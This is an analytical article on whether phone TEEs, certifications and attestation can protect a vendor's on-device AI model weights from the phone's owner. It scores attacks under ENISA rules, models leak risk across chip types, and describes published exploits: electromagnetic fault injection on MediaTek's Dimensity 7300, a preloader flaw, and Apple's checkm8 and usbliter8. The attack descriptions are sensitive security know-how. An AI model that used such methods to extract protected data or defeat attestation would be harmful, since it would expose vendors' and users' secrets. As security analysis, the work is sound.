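The attack's total is 13 + 6 = 19 points, in the range where a product resists only basic attackers. If the attack exposed something the certificate was meant to protect, the product would fall two points short of the TEE threshold and twelve short of the AVA_VAN.5 threshold.

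Small changes in the assumptions can move the result across a threshold. If only an expert could repeat the attack, the total would be 21. If opening the phone and positioning the coil took a few hours, it would be 22. ENISA lists electromagnetic fault equipment as specialised but tells evaluators to go mainly by price, so a setup costing less than €10,000 could arguably count as standard. That would lower the original total to 15, too low for any rating. In a real evaluation, the laboratory, the developer and the certification body would argue over these choices, and the certification body would decide.

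Evaluators also score only attacks that reach the protected data. Making the chip skip a single instruction is not enough by itself, so they must consider the remaining steps too. For an AI model, those steps could be loading altered software, obtaining the model key and copying the weights out of memory.

The rules are harsher for a secret that every unit shares. If an attacker obtains a master key common to all the cards while developing the attack, ENISA generally allows no points for exploitation, because the script can include the key. The same applies to model weights that are identical on every phone, since nobody needs to attack a second phone after the first extraction. On that reasoning, the electromagnetic attack scores 13, well below the lowest band.

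### Software attacks and Google's hypervisor

O'Donoghue, who chairs GlobalPlatform's group of attack experts, argues that the smart-card rules fit phones poorly. The rules focus on physical attacks because card software is simple. TEEs contain much more code, receive regular updates, and mostly need protection from remote attackers. They also tend to use separate keys for each device, so losing one key is less serious than losing a key that many cards share.

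O'Donoghue's example is an attack on Qualcomm's TEE that starts from a compromised Android media process. The attacker first exploits flaws in a trusted app for copy protection to run their own code in it. They then overwrite a pointer in the TEE's operating system and take control of it too. The attack uses four vulnerabilities, each of which scores only 6 to 8 points for identification.

ENISA's rules score the whole path once, so these points do not add up to 24 or more. If one expert took over a month to identify the chain with standard equipment, identification would score 5 + 5 + 1 = 11. A layman repeating it in minutes on an ordinary computer would add 2, for a total of 13. This rough score is six points below that of the electromagnetic attack, although the software attack would be much easier to distribute.

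A laboratory that found such a chain would have to fail the TEE, but it might not find one in the time available. O'Donoghue's group is working on ways to examine large amounts of code within a limited evaluation, and lists AI agents as a new factor in how long it takes to find and exploit a flaw. O'Donoghue points out that most software flaws turn out to be unexploitable and that successful remote attacks on TEEs in use are rare.

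Google's certificate for pKVM, the hypervisor that isolates Android's protected virtual machines, comes from a different scheme, the Security Evaluation Standard for IoT Platforms (SESIP). Its highest level, Level 5, uses AVA_VAN.5, the same vulnerability grade as the security chips from Qualcomm and Infineon. pKVM does not necessarily resist the same attacks as those chips, because a grade applies only to the product and threats that the developer defines in a document called the security target, and SESIP treats resistance to physical attack as a separate claim.

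O'Donoghue refers to the pKVM evaluation under the heading "Software-only evaluation?". This suggests that the laboratory tested the hypervisor's code rather than a phone's chips and wiring, though the slides do not define the scope. The certificate gives a vendor good evidence that malware, or an owner who controls Android, would struggle to get into a protected machine through the hypervisor. It is evidence that the weights would survive a physical attack only if the security target includes one.

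### Checking a certificate against a real phone

The exact product named on a certificate matters because a phone adds parts that the laboratory may not have tested. T-Head's certificate covers a TEE on a chip, and GlobalPlatform has a separate category for a TEE on a finished device. A phone maker can build on a chip's certificate with a shorter evaluation of the differences. Without that evaluation, the vendor has to trust that the phone maker set up the chip safely.

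Debugging is one thing that can go wrong at this stage. The protection profile has optional modules for debug access and for attempts to restore old data, but GlobalPlatform lists no modules on T-Head's certificate. A vendor would want to know how the finished phone handles both.

The TEE profile also excludes trusted apps and Android from the evaluated product. If the vendor writes a trusted app that decrypts a model and accidentally returns the weights to Android, the TEE's certificate remains valid. The vendor would need a separate review of that app, and of any graphics processor or AI accelerator that receives the weights.

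Certificates also apply to particular versions. Qualcomm (2021) wrote its security target for version 5.8 of its TEE on the Snapdragon 865, so a vendor could not assume the same result for a later chip. ANSSI warns that even an unchanged product becomes less resistant as new attacks appear. An owner can keep a phone for years and wait for a better attack. ENISA expects to revise its equipment ratings as tools become cheaper and easier to obtain.

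## Why is a vendor's model harder to protect than a user's key?

Certification points measure how hard an attack is, but they reflect little of how many people have a reason to try it or how much one success exposes. On the same phone, with the same certificate, a vendor's model is harder to protect than a user's key for three reasons. First, the model must be protected from the phone's owner, who can do things that malware and thieves cannot. Second, the phone has to unlock the model by itself, whereas unlocking a user's key can also require a passcode that the attacker lacks. Third, one stolen copy of the weights exposes the model everywhere, while a stolen key exposes one user. All three reasons have exceptions, and a vendor can reduce the disadvantage but not remove it.

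### What malware, a thief and the owner can do

The table compares a typical attacker of each kind. Malware and the thief want the user's secrets, and the owner wants the vendor's model.

| | Malware | Thief | Owner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Remote, through an app or a file | Holds the phone, usually locked | Holds the phone and can unlock it |
| Passcode | Unknown, but the malware can act while the phone is unlocked | Usually unknown | Known |
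| Control of Android | Only by exploiting flaws | Only by exploiting flaws, from outside the lock screen | Can install any tool, and can replace Android if the maker allows it |
| Time | Until an update or the user removes it | Until the user cancels cards and changes passwords | No limit |
| Spare phones | Useful for practice | Useful for practice | Any phone with the model on it will do |
| Choice of phone | Whatever the victims use | Whatever the victim uses | The weakest phone the vendor supports |

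Recent defences against theft, such as those Google describes in Android 16, do little against the owner. One setting blocks USB data transfers while the phone is locked and restarts a phone that has stayed locked for a long time, such as 72 hours. Another requires a fingerprint or face before sensitive actions, in case a thief has watched the user type the PIN. An owner can unlock the phone, use their own fingerprint, or leave the settings off.

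Spare phones make the biggest difference to physical attacks that can destroy a chip. Suppose an attack succeeds one time in ten and ruins the phone otherwise. A thief who wants one person's data has one phone, and so a 10% chance. Someone who wants the model can buy more phones, and after n attempts the chance of success is

1 − 0.9ⁿ

which passes 90% at 22 phones. On average the attacker would need ten, or $5,000 worth at an assumed $500 each.

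When a vendor ships a model to millions of phone owners, only one of them has to extract it for the protection to fail. Most owners can only follow instructions, as Arm assumed in 2008, and almost none are as well equipped as an intelligence agency that has seized a phone, but they may include security researchers and competitors.

### Unlocking the bootloader

On many Android phones, the owner can take control of Android without exploiting any flaw. The bootloader, which loads Android at start-up, normally accepts only software the phone maker has approved. The Android Open Source Project's *Lock and unlock the bootloader* explains how an owner can lift that restriction. The owner turns on an option in the developer settings, sends a command from a computer and accepts a warning on the phone. The settings are behind the lock screen, so a thief without the passcode can't reach them.

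The phone then erases the user's data and should also clear its memory, in case anything readable remains there. After that, according to the Android Open Source Project's *Device state*, it shows a warning at each start but loads the operating system even without a valid signature. The owner can then download the model again.

Some of the software beneath Android can stay locked after the owner unlocks the bootloader. The Android Open Source Project recommends a separate lock on the parts that the phone needs to reach the bootloader, such as the first start-up stage, and the owner must press a physical button to unlock them. A model that the phone decrypts only in the TEE could therefore still have some protection that weights in an ordinary app's memory would lack.

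Several makers restricted unlocking in 2025 and 2026:

- Samsung appeared to be removing the option worldwide with One UI 8, its version of Android, as Android Authority reported in *Samsung may be killing bootloader unlocking on all phones* (2025). Previously only its US models lacked it.
- Xiaomi removed the request form in China around January 2026. Owners there had rarely succeeded anyway, according to Pplware's *Xiaomi aperta o cerco e remove opção de desbloqueio do bootloader*. Owners of its global models could still unlock them after a wait of about 30 days.
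- OnePlus requires an application for newer phones sold in mainland China but lets owners elsewhere use the standard procedure, write madeline-yana and jotkause, in *Keeping track of companies that "care about your data"*.

That last page, zenfyr.dev's *Bootloader Unlock*, belongs to a community project that opposes the restrictions and sorts makers by how strict they are. It lists Apple, Samsung, Huawei and Vivo among the makers that offer no way to unlock the bootloader without a workaround. Motorola, OPPO and Xiaomi allow unlocking under certain conditions. Google, OnePlus and Sony require an online account or a waiting period, while brands such as Nothing require neither.

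The developers of GrapheneOS, a privacy-focused version of Android, expect Google to start locking its Pixel phones, as Simons (2026) reported in *GrapheneOS claims Google is now waging war against it*. The prediction comes from a project in dispute with Google, and Google had not responded when the article appeared on 20 November 2026. At the time, Motorola was planning to sell a phone with GrapheneOS.

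The listed restrictions give a model vendor limited protection, because an owner who wants the model can buy any supported phone that still allows unlocking. Samsung's policy therefore protects the model only if the vendor also refuses to run it on unlocked phones from other makers.

### Old software and new flaws

An owner may also prefer old software whose flaws are public. Makers block downgrades with fuses that record the minimum acceptable version. OnePlus reportedly added such a fuse to several phones in January 2026, and software cannot reverse it, according to Android Authority's *New OnePlus updates can permanently lock your phone's software future* (2026). Google introduced similar protection on the Pixel 6 and Pixel 8 in May 2025, citing vulnerabilities in older versions, according to PhoneArena's *Google may put another annoying limitation on Pixel 10 users*.

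The fuse changes only when the owner installs the update. Android Authority advised readers who wanted to modify their phones to avoid the affected versions. Someone trying to get a model can do the same, or buy a used phone that nobody has updated. The vendor therefore benefits from the fuse only if it requires a recent version before releasing the model.

A locked phone with current software may still have undiscovered flaws. In August 2026 the security company Calif reported that one of its researchers, Lukas Maar, had spent a few weeks looking for a way for an ordinary app to take full control of Android on as many phones as possible. Maar succeeded on five phones from Samsung, Xiaomi, Oppo and OnePlus, all with locked bootloaders and unmodified July 2026 software. Maar targeted code that the phone makers had added to Android and that each maker uses across much of its range, whichever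 chip a phone has.

Maar is a professional, and few owners could repeat the research from scratch. But a phone attacked in this way has started normally with approved software, so an attestation of its start-up state would show no problem. The attack gives the owner the same access to Android's memory as unlocking the phone would, without the erasure or the warning.

### A passcode helps the user's key but not the vendor's

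Better software could remove many of those flaws. The difference between the two keys would remain, because it comes from what the attacker already has. In simplified form, the phone calculates a key for the user's files as

K_user = F(S, passcode)

where S is the secret in the chip and F is a one-way function. A thief has the chip but not the passcode, and someone who has only watched the user type the passcode lacks the chip.

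A vendor's key has to work without a secret that the owner lacks:

K_vendor = F(S, "model")

Here "model" is only a label. In practice, the vendor's server would encrypt the model key so that only a private key on that phone can decrypt it, but the phone would protect that private key in the same way. Adding the passcode to the formula would protect the model from a thief but not from the owner, who can type it in.

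In the strictest class in Apple's *Data Protection classes*, the key that protects files depends on both the passcode and the UID, Apple's name for the chip's secret. In the "No Protection" class, it depends on the UID alone. Apple says that because the device then stores everything needed to decrypt the files, encryption "only affords the benefit of fast remote wipe".

Apple's sentence is about files that are available whenever iOS is running, so it understates the protection of a key that only a TEE can use. A vendor can also add conditions that the owner has to defeat. But Apple's reasoning still applies to the model, because the phone already contains every secret needed to decrypt it.

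The default data protection class for third-party apps on iPhones uses the passcode, so a model stored in an app's files automatically gets passcode protection. This doesn't protect the model from the person who set the passcode.

### How long guessing takes

Apple's *Passcodes and passwords* gives the figures needed to work out what a passcode adds. Because the calculation requires the chip's secret, an attacker must make each guess on the phone itself. Apple also makes the calculation deliberately slow, at about 80 milliseconds per attempt. Trying N possible codes therefore takes up to

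N × 0.08 seconds

and half that on average. The table assumes that the user chose the code at random.

| Passcode | Possible codes | Time to try all, with no attempt limit | Chance of success in ten guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six digits | 10⁶ = 1,000,000 | 80,000 seconds, or about 22 hours | 1 in 100,000 |
| Six lowercase letters or digits | 36⁶ = 2,176,782,336 | About 5.5 years | About 1 in 218 million |

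Apple gives the same figure of over five and a half years for the six-character code. So without a limit on attempts, an attacker could guess a six-digit PIN in less than a day.

The Secure Enclave limits PIN guessing by making the attacker wait one minute after the fourth wrong guess, a delay that grows to eight hours after the ninth. A tenth wrong guess disables the phone until someone connects it to a computer. The delays before the tenth guess total 12 hours and 21 minutes, longer than an attacker without delays would need, on average, to find a six-digit PIN. Real users often choose dates and simple patterns, so a thief's chances are better than the table shows, but ten guesses are still very few.

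A limit on attempts can't protect the vendor's key, because the owner doesn't need to guess it if they can make the phone use it, even if the key is a random number far too long to guess. The phone has to decrypt the model with that key whenever the user opens the app, perhaps dozens of times a day.

The passcode still helps if a laboratory reads the secret out of the chip. The attacker could then move the guessing to other computers. With 1,000 processors, each taking 80 milliseconds per guess, trying every six-digit PIN would take 80 seconds, and trying every six-character code would take about two days. Trying every ten-character code of the same kind would take more than 9,000 years. A user with a long passcode can therefore keep files secret even after the chip's secret has been read, whereas the same attack would give the vendor's key to the owner at once.

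### When the passcode is not protecting the user

The user's advantage is smaller on a phone that someone has unlocked since it last started. For data in Apple's default class for third-party apps, the phone keeps the decrypted class key in memory from the first unlock until it restarts, even while the screen is locked. A thief who can exploit a flaw in such a phone may not need the passcode. Android's automatic restart addresses this by removing keys from memory. For data in Apple's strictest class, the phone discards the decrypted class key shortly after the user locks the screen, within 10 seconds if the phone requires the passcode immediately.

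Malware that controls an app while the phone is unlocked can read whatever the app reads, so it may not need the passcode. A user's files and a vendor's model can therefore be about equally exposed to malware. The passcode protects the files better than the model only when the attacker has the phone and the user doesn't cooperate. It doesn't protect the model from an owner who wants it, because the owner can enter the passcode.

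### Conditions a vendor can put on its key

A vendor can make its key depend on the phone's software, as Android's protected virtual machines do. To help protect user data when the phone starts in unusual modes such as recovery, Apple's Secure Enclave similarly includes "seed bits" when it derives keys from the UID, which creates separate sets of keys. But the software state is not a secret, so an owner who starts the approved software still gets the right key.

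Android offers further controls on keys in secure hardware, but most of them work less well against the owner than against other attackers:

- A key can require the user to authenticate first, or work only while the phone is unlocked. The owner can meet both conditions.
- A key can have a limited number of uses. This could stop an attacker from making thousands of fraudulent payments, but decrypting the model once is enough to copy it.
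- Android ties keys to the operating system version and security update. If the owner goes back to an older version with a known flaw, keys from the newer version stop working. This does hinder the owner, though not one who finds a flaw in the current version.

The vendor could also keep part of the key on its server and send it each time the app starts. That part would act like a passcode that the owner doesn't know. But the model would no longer work offline, and the phone would still hold the complete key and the decrypted weights while running the model.

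Even when the key is protected, the decrypted weights still need protection. In Apple's file encryption, the Secure Enclave unwraps each file's key and passes it in a temporary encrypted form to a hardware engine, which decrypts the file as the phone reads it from storage. The main processor never has access to the key, but it receives the decrypted file.

### One user's loss or everyone's

If someone extracts a user's key, the damage is usually limited to that user. O'Donoghue contrasts phones, which usually have separate keys, with smart cards, which often share one. However, O'Donoghue adds that an attack on phones becomes catastrophic if it also makes it easy to recover keys from other phones.

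The key that unlocks a model can be unique to the phone, but the model's weights are the same on every phone with that version. The vendor has therefore stored a shared secret, like a smart card's, on hardware whose designers expected each phone's secrets to be unique.

This changes what an attacker needs from a class break. Removing the software restrictions from n phones costs D/n + c per phone, where D is the cost of the research and c the cost of each repetition. If m people want a copy of the model, one of them attacks one phone and shares the file:

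(D + c)/m

per person, plus the trivial cost of copying. The attack can be slow, unreliable and destructive, because nobody has to repeat it. Attacks that would be useless for unlocking thousands of phones can therefore be good enough to steal a model, and a vendor can't dismiss them because they don't scale.

### The chance that at least one phone type fails

A vendor that supports many phones needs all of them to hold. Suppose it supports several types of chip, and pᵢ is the chance that someone extracts the weights from a phone with chip type i while the model is still valuable. If the types fail independently, the chance of a leak is

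P(leak) = 1 − ∏(1 − pᵢ)

The product is the chance that every type survives. For 20 types at 5% each,

P(leak) = 1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64

or about 64%. The 5% is an assumption, since nobody has measured this risk. But each type would be 95% likely to survive, which sounds respectable, and the vendor would still probably lose the model.

The same assumptions are much less alarming for users. On average, one of the 20 types fails. If users are spread evenly across the types, about 5% of them have a phone that an attacker could break, and the attacker still has to reach each phone.

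| Supported chip types | Chance of a leak per type | Chance that the model leaks |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 5% | 64% |
| 10 | 5% | 40% |
| 5 | 5% | 23% |
| 20 | 1% | 18% |
| 19 ordinary types and one weak one | 5%, and 30% for the weak type | 74% |

To keep the overall risk at 10% with 20 types, the vendor would need each type's risk to be about 0.5%, a tenth of the original assumption. The formula also leaves out leaks from the vendor's own servers and staff.

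A vendor may well have to support that many devices. Google's *Overview of the ML Kit GenAI APIs* lists more than 60 phones and tablets, from 13 brands, that offer features based on Gemini Nano, the company's small language model for phones. Many of these devices share a chip, so there are fewer chip types than devices. For the feature that lets apps send free-form prompts, Google lists two versions of the model, each on about 30 devices. If every device with a given version has the same weights, a leak from one device exposes that version on all of them, but doesn't expose the other version.

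### When phones share a flaw

In March 2026, a flaw in Qualcomm's start-up code allowed people to unlock the bootloader on Xiaomi phones where this had been very hard. The chip in those phones also powers the OnePlus 15 and Samsung's Galaxy S26 Ultra, and Android Authority's *New Qualcomm exploit chain brings bootloader unlocking freedom to Android flagships* warned that other phones with it could also be vulnerable, perhaps through a different combination of flaws. All three makers have phones with this chip on Google's Gemini Nano list. Calif's results show that phones from one maker can also share a flaw across different chips, so chip types do not fail independently and counting them is only an approximation.

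If each type's own risk stays at 5%, shared flaws make a leak less likely than the formula suggests. In the extreme case one flaw breaks all 20 types or none, and the chance of a leak is just 5%. An intermediate case is more realistic. Suppose there is a 2% chance of a flaw that affects every type, and each type has enough separate risk to bring its total to 5%. The separate risk is then about 3.1%, and

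P(leak) = 1 − 0.98 × 0.969²⁰ ≈ 0.47

or 47% instead of 64%.

The risk per type may not stay the same, though. Code that runs on hundreds of millions of phones attracts more researchers and criminals than code on one obscure model, because a flaw in it is worth more. If that attention raised the chance of a flaw common to all the phones to 20%, the vendor's risk would be at least 20%, however secure the parts that differ between phones were. Shared flaws also make the leak harder to contain, because the vendor can stop supporting one chip type that fails but has no safer phones to fall back on if they all fail together.

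For users, shared flaws make it more likely that a great many phones become vulnerable on the same day, which is the catastrophe O'Donoghue warns of, though they don't change the average number of vulnerable phones. The vendor has already lost the model when the first phone fails, so it loses little more when the attack spreads to others.

### Encryption for each phone and refusing weak ones

The best reply to this argument is that a sensible vendor would encrypt the model separately for each phone and use attestation to refuse phones with unlocked bootloaders, outdated software or known flaws. The owner would then be limited to the weakest phone that the vendor accepts.

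Google's documentation says that a Gemini Nano feature for summarising text does not support phones with unlocked bootloaders, according to Android Authority's *Google confirms* (2025). Android Authority presumed that such restrictions are meant to limit what an adversary can learn about the software, and cited Sony, which had disabled some of its camera processing on unlocked phones a decade earlier. The quoted passage of Google's documentation does not give this reason.

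This is a good reply. In the table above, refusing the one weak type lowers the risk from 74% to 62%, and halving the number of ordinary types from 20 to 10 lowers it from 64% to 40%. Stricter requirements should also reduce the risk for the types that remain, because the owner has to find a new flaw instead of downloading a tool for an old one. If ten types each had a 1% risk, the total risk would be under 10%.

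However, the checks have to work. When Google began refusing to download Gemini Nano to unlocked Pixel 9 phones in 2024, users soon found a way to get the features running again, according to PiunikaWeb (2024). Google could block such a workaround with an update, but it could not recall any weights that someone had already copied.

Even a perfect check verifies the phone only at the moment of the download. An owner can buy an approved phone, install the model, disconnect the phone from the internet and wait for someone to publish a flaw in that version of the software. Protection against downgrades doesn't help, because the owner hasn't downgraded anything. The vendor could give the key an expiry date, but the phone's secure software would have to enforce it, and the new flaw might be in that software.

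Encrypting the model with a different key for each phone doesn't help at that point either, because every copy decrypts to the same weights. An owner with a fully approved phone and a new attack needs to decrypt their copy only once. If the software has no usable flaw, they can still attack the chip.

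## What has it cost to break phone chips with the device in hand?

Attacks on phone chips have taken a long time to develop but can be repeated quickly. In 2025, specialists spent about three months learning to take over a recent chip with electromagnetic pulses, and each takeover then took only minutes. Three other published attacks work over USB, and one of them finishes in under two seconds. Two of the four attacks are on chips from MediaTek, which makes the main chip in many Android phones, and two are on Apple chips. None of the researchers was trying to copy an AI model, so judging what each attack would give someone who wants a model's weights requires some inference.

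### Electromagnetic pulses against MediaTek's Dimensity 7300

Ledger sells devices that store cryptocurrency keys, and its research team, the Donjon, looks for weaknesses in its own and other companies' hardware. Ledger's *Is Your Smartphone's Hardware Safe?* (2025) describes how the engineers Charles Christen and Léo Benito attacked the Dimensity 7300. They chose this chip because it was recent, used in popular phones and made with an advanced 4-nanometre process. They wanted to know whether methods that work on simple microcontrollers would also work on such a chip.

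The engineers injected faults with a small coil, whose brief magnetic field can make the processor just below it skip an instruction or corrupt a value. A coil requires no changes to the circuit board, unlike other common methods such as disturbing the supply voltage. They still had to open the phone, take out the board and connect it to laboratory power supplies so that a computer could restart the chip repeatedly.

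They targeted the boot ROM. The ROM accepts a few repair commands from a connected computer when it finds no valid start-up software. These include requests to read or write memory, but the ROM normally refuses them for almost every address. A pulse at the right instant could make the processor skip the refusal.

The engineers expected to copy the ROM out piece by piece in this way, but one fault made the chip send out the entire ROM and the contents of its working memory. From this code, they worked out how a forbidden write could divert the processor to their own program. A few days later, they had that program running at EL3, the processor's highest privilege level.

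The project began in February 2025 and succeeded in the first days of May. Each attempt takes about a second and works between 0.1% and 1% of the time. A failure does no damage, because the chip simply restarts. If the attempts are independent, the average wait is

T = t / p

where t is the time per attempt and p is the chance that an attempt works. At p = 0.01, T is 100 seconds, or about 2 minutes. At p = 0.001, it is 1,000 seconds, or about 17 minutes. An unlucky attacker waits longer. A 95% chance of success takes roughly 3/p attempts, which means 5 minutes at the better rate and 50 at the worse one. The clock starts once the board is on the bench with the coil in the right place, so the first phone of the day takes longer than these figures suggest.

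Ledger gives no total cost. If two engineers worked full time for three months at $15,000 a month each, their labour would cost $90,000. If 10,000 people then shared a model extracted with the attack, the research would have cost $9 per person. The labour cost and the number of people are both assumptions, but even several times $90,000 is small compared with what a company may spend on training a model.

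MediaTek did not dispute the result, and it informed the affected phone makers. It replied that electromagnetic attacks were "out of scope" for a chip "designed for use in consumer products, not for applications such as finance", and that makers of products with higher requirements should build in their own countermeasures. Ledger has a commercial reason to call phones unsafe, since it sells the alternative. But MediaTek's reply confirms that it never undertook to stop an owner with an electromagnetic coil, which is what matters to a model vendor.

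This is the most useful of the four attacks for someone who wants a model's weights. An attacker who controls the boot ROM can replace all the software that loads after it, so in principle they could make the phone decrypt the weights and then read them from main memory. An altered TEE might also sign a false report that the phone started normally, which would defeat a vendor's server check.

Christen and Benito stopped well before that point. They ran their own code in the boot ROM but do not describe decrypting files or starting a modified phone. An attacker would still have to write start-up software that runs the vendor's app normally while exposing its memory. For a specialist, that is ordinary software engineering, though it could take weeks or months. Nobody would have to repeat the work for a second phone of the same type.

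### A flaw that takes 45 seconds over USB

In March 2026 Ledger disclosed a different attack on MediaTek phones. It exploits a programming error (CVE-2026-20435), so the attacker doesn't need a coil or have to open the phone. The Donjon connected a CMF Phone 1, made by the company Nothing, to a laptop by USB. Within 45 seconds, and without starting Android, they recovered the PIN, decrypted the storage and extracted the secret phrases that restore cryptocurrency wallets.

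Press reports sometimes confuse the two weaknesses. BlockEden.xyz's *45 Seconds to Drain Your Wallet* (2026), for example, attributes the 45-second theft to a boot ROM bug that no patch can fix. MediaTek's *March 2026 Product Security Bulletin* (2026) instead places the error in the preloader, the program that the boot ROM loads next. Phone makers can update the preloader, and MediaTek sent them a fix on 5 January 2026. The two are easy to confuse because the same team found both, and the Dimensity 7300 is one of the 35 chips MediaTek lists for the newer flaw.

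The attack takes keys from the phone before the operating system loads. According to The Block's *Ledger researchers expose Android flaw enabling wallet seed theft in seconds* (2026), the attacker can then decrypt a copy of the storage on another computer. The attacker can also find the PIN quickly, because the phone can no longer limit the number of guesses.

MediaTek rated the flaw as medium severity. In GCVE's *CVE-2026-20435* (2026), an entry in a public vulnerability database, the US cybersecurity agency CISA scores it 4.6 out of 10 and records no known exploitation. The need for physical access lowers the score. An otherwise identical flaw that worked over the internet would score 7.5, which counts as high. Getting hold of the phone is an obstacle for a stranger but not for its owner, so the score understates how exposed a vendor's AI model is to the phone's owner.

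Ledger, Trustonic and MediaTek have given different accounts of the cause. Trustonic makes Kinibi, TEE software used in some phones with MediaTek chips. Ledger's technology chief, Charles Guillemet, says in Android Authority's *Security researchers broke into a MediaTek-powered Nothing phone in just 45 seconds* that the phones at risk are those that combine MediaTek processors with Trustonic's TEE. The researchers estimate that these make up 25% of Android phones.

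Trustonic objected, telling Android Authority in *That major MediaTek security flaw may have affected more Android phones* that the same version of Kinibi did not have the problem on other companies' chips, that not all MediaTek chips use its software, and that it had not needed to update its software. Trustonic would not confirm whether the CMF Phone 1 uses Kinibi. Ledger had not answered questions about the flaw's scope when the article appeared.

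MediaTek's bulletin supports Trustonic on where the error was, since MediaTek found it in its own preloader and supplied the fix, but it does not settle which TEEs were exposed. Mitchell (2026), in *Critical MediaTek flaw lets attackers steal phone crypto*, reports a version of Ledger's account that fits both positions, in which the weakness is in MediaTek's start-up chain but can affect any security software that relies on the seed, or starting secret, from that chain. Even an error-free TEE can calculate its keys from a seed that an attacker has already read.

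An owner who wants a model already knows the PIN, so the useful result of the attack is the decrypted storage. It contains every app's private files, including any model that an app stored without further encryption, and the owner gets it without unlocking the bootloader or erasing the phone. If the vendor added its own layer of encryption, whether the owner can read the model depends on whether the key for that layer also comes from the leaked seed. A key in a separate security chip should stay secret. The attack does not by itself give control of the running phone, so it would not expose weights that exist in plaintext only in protected memory.

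The update may also come too late for some phones. If the seed comes from fuses in the chip, as such secrets usually do, an update can block later reads but cannot change the seed. An owner could read the seed, install the update, and then present the vendor's server with a fully patched phone whose secret they already know.

### Two attacks on Apple's boot ROM

Researchers have published two boot ROM attacks on Apple's chips since 2019. Both start with the phone in DFU mode, a repair mode in which the ROM waits for software over USB, and let the attacker run code before iOS loads. Apple can't fix either flaw in phones it has already sold.

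The earlier one, checkm8, appeared in 2019 and affects chips from the A5 to the A11, used in iPhones from the 4S to the X. Most of these chips can be attacked with only a computer and a cable, but the A5 also requires a small programmable board. Security Affairs' *usbliter8 Brings Unpatchable BootROM Exploit to Apple A12 and A13 Devices* reports that jailbreakers (people who remove Apple's software restrictions) and forensic investigators used checkm8 for years.

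The next public attack came almost seven years later. On 18 June 2026 the security company Paradigm Shift released the attack code and a technical description, *Introducing usbliter8* (2026). The attack works on two Apple Watch chips and on the A12 and A13 chips, which are found in iPhones from the XS and XR to the 11 series and the second-generation SE.

The underlying bug is in the USB controller, which Apple licenses from the chip design company Synopsys. The controller keeps track of the memory address where incoming data should go. Unusually small packets make that address wrong, so later data is written to the wrong places, including memory the boot ROM is using. On the A11, Apple's own code prevents this by correcting the address after every packet. From the A14 onwards, a hardware guard appears to limit where the controller can write. The A12 and A13 have neither protection.

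On the A12, taking control from there was straightforward. The A13 marks some of the addresses stored in memory with cryptographic codes so the processor can detect changes to them, and Paradigm Shift needed a long series of extra steps to get around this. The finished attack works on both chips. It takes less than two seconds, according to The Hacker News' *Unpatchable 'usbliter8' Exploit Breaks Apple A12 and A13 SecureROM Boot Chain* (2026).

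To run usbliter8, an attacker needs a small programmable hobbyist board, which typically costs under $20, because a computer's ordinary USB hardware can't send packets so far outside the standard. Elcomsoft's *A12 usbliter8 BootROM sigpatches* (2026) describes the first public version as awkward to use, because it could start altered software only in an unusual format and its other function required special debugging equipment. Elcomsoft, which sells tools for extracting data from phones, published an improved version for the A12 on 15 July, 27 days after the original. It can read and write memory and works with many existing tools.

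Apple told SecurityWeek that devices with A14 or newer chips are unaffected, and that the attack does not bypass the encryption of files, photos or messages.

### What the Secure Enclave still protects

Apple's second point is correct when the attacker is a thief. The attacks take over the main processor but not the Secure Enclave, which still requires the passcode for most of the user's files and limits guesses. Trail of Bits' *Tethered jailbreaks are back* (2019), written after checkm8 appeared, says that Apple's threat model for the Enclave already included another boot ROM exploit. If someone switches the chip into its debugging mode, the Enclave changes the key that it combines with the passcode, which makes the existing files unreadable.

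Someone who wants the files therefore needs a second attack, on the Enclave itself. Paradigm Shift warned that control of the boot ROM opens more ways to look for one, but did not demonstrate any.

The Enclave protects a model much less against the phone's owner, who can enter the passcode. The owner could use either attack to start an altered iOS, open the vendor's app and read the weights from its memory or its files.

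An owner who alters the phone's system faces two obstacles. First, the Enclave uses separate sets of keys when a phone starts in unusual modes, so the altered system may not be able to open existing files. The owner could get around this by downloading the model again, provided the app works on the altered system. Second, the vendor's server could refuse a phone that fails an integrity check, though how well this works depends on whether the altered system can fake the check.

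A vendor can avoid both attacks by supporting only iPhones with an A14 chip or newer. Requiring a recent version of iOS would exclude only some of the vulnerable phones. The iPhone XS, XS Max and XR, which have an A12 chip, cannot run iOS 26 or 27, but the iPhone 11, which has the vulnerable A13, can run iOS 26.

### Are attacks getting cheaper?

The equipment for fault injection has become easier to obtain. In 2008 Arm classed disturbing a running chip as an attack that needs a laboratory. Ledger's engineers did it with a pulse generator and a control board whose designs the company has published. A hardware security researcher quoted in Raspberry Pi's *30000 badges and still no hack* said such attacks are now "available to essentially anyone with some basic skill".

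That researcher was talking about the RP2350, a cheap microcontroller that Raspberry Pi designed to resist these attacks. Raspberry Pi invited people to break it, and several succeeded, according to the company's *Security through transparency*. One of them disturbed the supply voltage long enough to corrupt a single instruction. Defences of this kind evidently do not make a chip safe. But a phone's main chip is far more complex than a microcontroller, and before 2025 it was reasonable to expect that complexity to defeat amateurs' equipment. Ledger's result removes much of that hope for one current chip, though it is little evidence of how many others could be broken.

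By contrast, Apple seems to have made boot ROM attacks harder in its more recent chips, although a handful of cases over seven years is thin evidence for any trend. On most of the chips it affects, checkm8 needs only an ordinary computer, while usbliter8 always needs a special board. The A13 took more work to attack than the A12, and the published attack fails on the A14. Attacks on older chips also get easier after publication, as the A12 attack did within a month through Elcomsoft's improvements.

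AI has started to reduce the cost of finding and exploiting software flaws. Calif, the company whose researcher took over five locked Android phones in August 2026, jailbroke an iPhone 18 Pro on stage in Paris that October. The attack got past Memory Integrity Enforcement, a hardware defence Apple had introduced a year earlier, and survived a restart. A week later Calif jailbroke the folding iPhone Duo on the day it went on sale.

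iTnews' *Apple rains on MIE-bypassing iPhone jailbreak parade with iOS update* connects this to earlier work in which Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview helped Calif build an attack on the same defence in Apple's M5 computer chip. That took less than a week. How much AI contributed to the iPhone attacks is less clear. Daily Pakistan's *iPhone Duo Hacked within Hours of Launch as iOS 27 Security Flaw* mentions reports that it helped, but Calif has not explained which tools it used or for what.

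The same tools help defenders. On 26 October, ten days after the Paris demonstration, Apple released iOS 27.2, which fixed most of the flaws behind the jailbreaks. The update closed 163 vulnerabilities, and in its notes Apple credited Anthropic on three of the fixes and OpenAI on four, together about 4%. The share of AI-assisted finds is probably higher, because an independent researcher who used an AI model would be credited under their own name.

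Faster fixes help a vendor only if it refuses to run the model on older versions. Some owners who want fixes also get them late. In September 2026 Apple fixed a graphics flaw that attackers may already have used against specific people, but iTnews notes that the iPhone XS and XR got the fix four weeks after newer models.

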